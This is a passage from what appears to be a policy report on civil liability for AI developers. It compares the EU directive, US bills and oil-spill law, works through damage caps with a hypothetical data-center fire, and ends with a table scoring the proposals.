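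The directive is strong on the other features. The victim needs no contract with the manufacturer, and no contract term can exclude the manufacturer's liability. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers but not a company that publishes a model to sell related services.

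The directive leaves in place victims' claims under national contract law and fault-based tort law. Those laws differ on when victims can recover financial loss, much as the laws of American states do. French law lets a person recover money lost through another's fault if the loss is direct and certain. German law generally requires injury to a listed interest, such as the body or property. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025.

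### What it would cost to cover financial loss

The main objection to a broad statute is Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability. Proximate cause would exclude some remote claims, but judges would have to develop that limit case by case.

Insurance could make the exposure bearable only if insurers were willing to sell it. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes them as entering "uncharted territory" because models fail unpredictably, which makes foreseeability and causation hard to establish. Financial losses are also likely to fall on many policyholders at once. A car insurer can pay for one crash out of premiums from thousands of drivers who did not crash that day, but CrowdStrike's faulty update hit its customers all at about the same time.

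Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that varying state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers (reported in Weil 2025, *The case for AI liability*). This objection applies more strongly to the AI LEAD Act, which covers anyone who writes an AI system, than to the Future of Life Institute's bills, which cover only a few large companies.

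Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Under a negligence standard, an internal test showing that a model deceives customers becomes evidence against the developer that ran it. The AI LEAD Act's rule on warnings reduces this effect because it covers what the developer should have foreseen as well as what it knew, so ignorance is not a complete defense. Strict liability reduces it further, because a developer that has to pay whether or not it knew of a flaw saves money by finding it first. This is probably the best argument for the CLAIM Act's standard. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) likewise describes liability as a financial incentive to test for risks before release.

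Fathom, a group that favors independent private oversight of AI, has a different doubt about negligence suits. Judges and juries without technical expertise would decide what had been reasonable years after the event, when the field had changed so much that developers might learn little from the decision. Strict liability avoids part of that problem because the jury does not have to judge the developer's conduct, but it would still have to decide whether a model was defective.

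#### Ways to limit the exposure

Congress has already faced most of these difficulties in legislating on oil spills. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the party responsible for a spill liable without proof of carelessness, and lets claimants recover profits lost because the spill damaged property or natural resources, even if the claimants did not own what was damaged. It caps liability unless the responsible party was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. Ship owners must show they can pay up to the cap, usually through insurance, and a federal fund covers some unpaid claims. The statute also preserves states' power to impose further liability.

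After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, BP waived a $75 million liability cap and paid billions of dollars to people and businesses along the Gulf Coast. A 2012 settlement divided the region into zones and calculated payments with formulas based on each business's revenue. The zone lines were arbitrary in the way that troubled Cuéllar in the Porter Ranch case. But a judge has to justify an arbitrary line to the businesses just outside it, while negotiators and legislators can set one in advance and explain it as a compromise.

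An AI statute could combine similar limits. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for more work on combining different approaches to liability for AI agents. The data-center fire shows what each limit would do to the $200 million loss:

- A rule covering only direct victims would let the 400 businesses recover but not their customers and suppliers. The developer would pay $170 million.
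- A $75 million cap on financial loss alone, with physical harm and its consequences paid in full, would give each business half of its loss. The developer would pay $95 million.
- A fault threshold, such as gross negligence for financial loss, would leave the total at $20 million unless skipping the tests was bad enough to qualify.
- Compulsory insurance would not change what the developer owed, but it would make payment more likely. It would work best with a cap, because few insurers would cover an unlimited sum.

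A gross negligence threshold would reward developers for not looking for risks, because the best evidence of gross negligence is usually a warning that the company ignored. A legislature that wanted this threshold could provide that skipping standard safety tests meets it. A damages cap combined with a rule for direct victims seems better, since it limits the developer's exposure without discouraging testing.

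### Scoring the proposals

State bills cannot protect themselves from a later act of Congress, so the last column shows "Up to Congress" for them.

| Proposal | Covers purely financial loss | No contract needed | Victims can sue | Limits waivers | Preserves state claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Depends on final text | Yes | Yes | Depends on final text | Depends on final text |
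| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Yes | Individuals only | Yes | Mostly; common law not named |
| Blackburn's draft | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes, except state rules on catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Depends on final text | Yes | Probably | Third parties rarely sign any | Stronger state laws survive |
| Hawley–Murphy hacking bill | Probably, for hacking | Probably | Probably | Depends on final text | Depends on final text |
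| Rhode Island S 358 | For acts like fraud | Yes | Yes, if not users | Non-users rarely sign any | Up to Congress |
| New Jersey A5607 | Doubtful | Yes, but users only | Yes | Depends on final text | Up to Congress |
| Model product liability bill | Depends on the state's existing rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, between businesses | Up to Congress |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No claim created | No | No | Up to Congress |
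| Logue's scheme | No | Yes | Through an agency, not a court | Not specified | No, for covered harms |
| EU directive | No, but covers personal data loss | Yes | Natural persons only | Yes | Yes, for national law |
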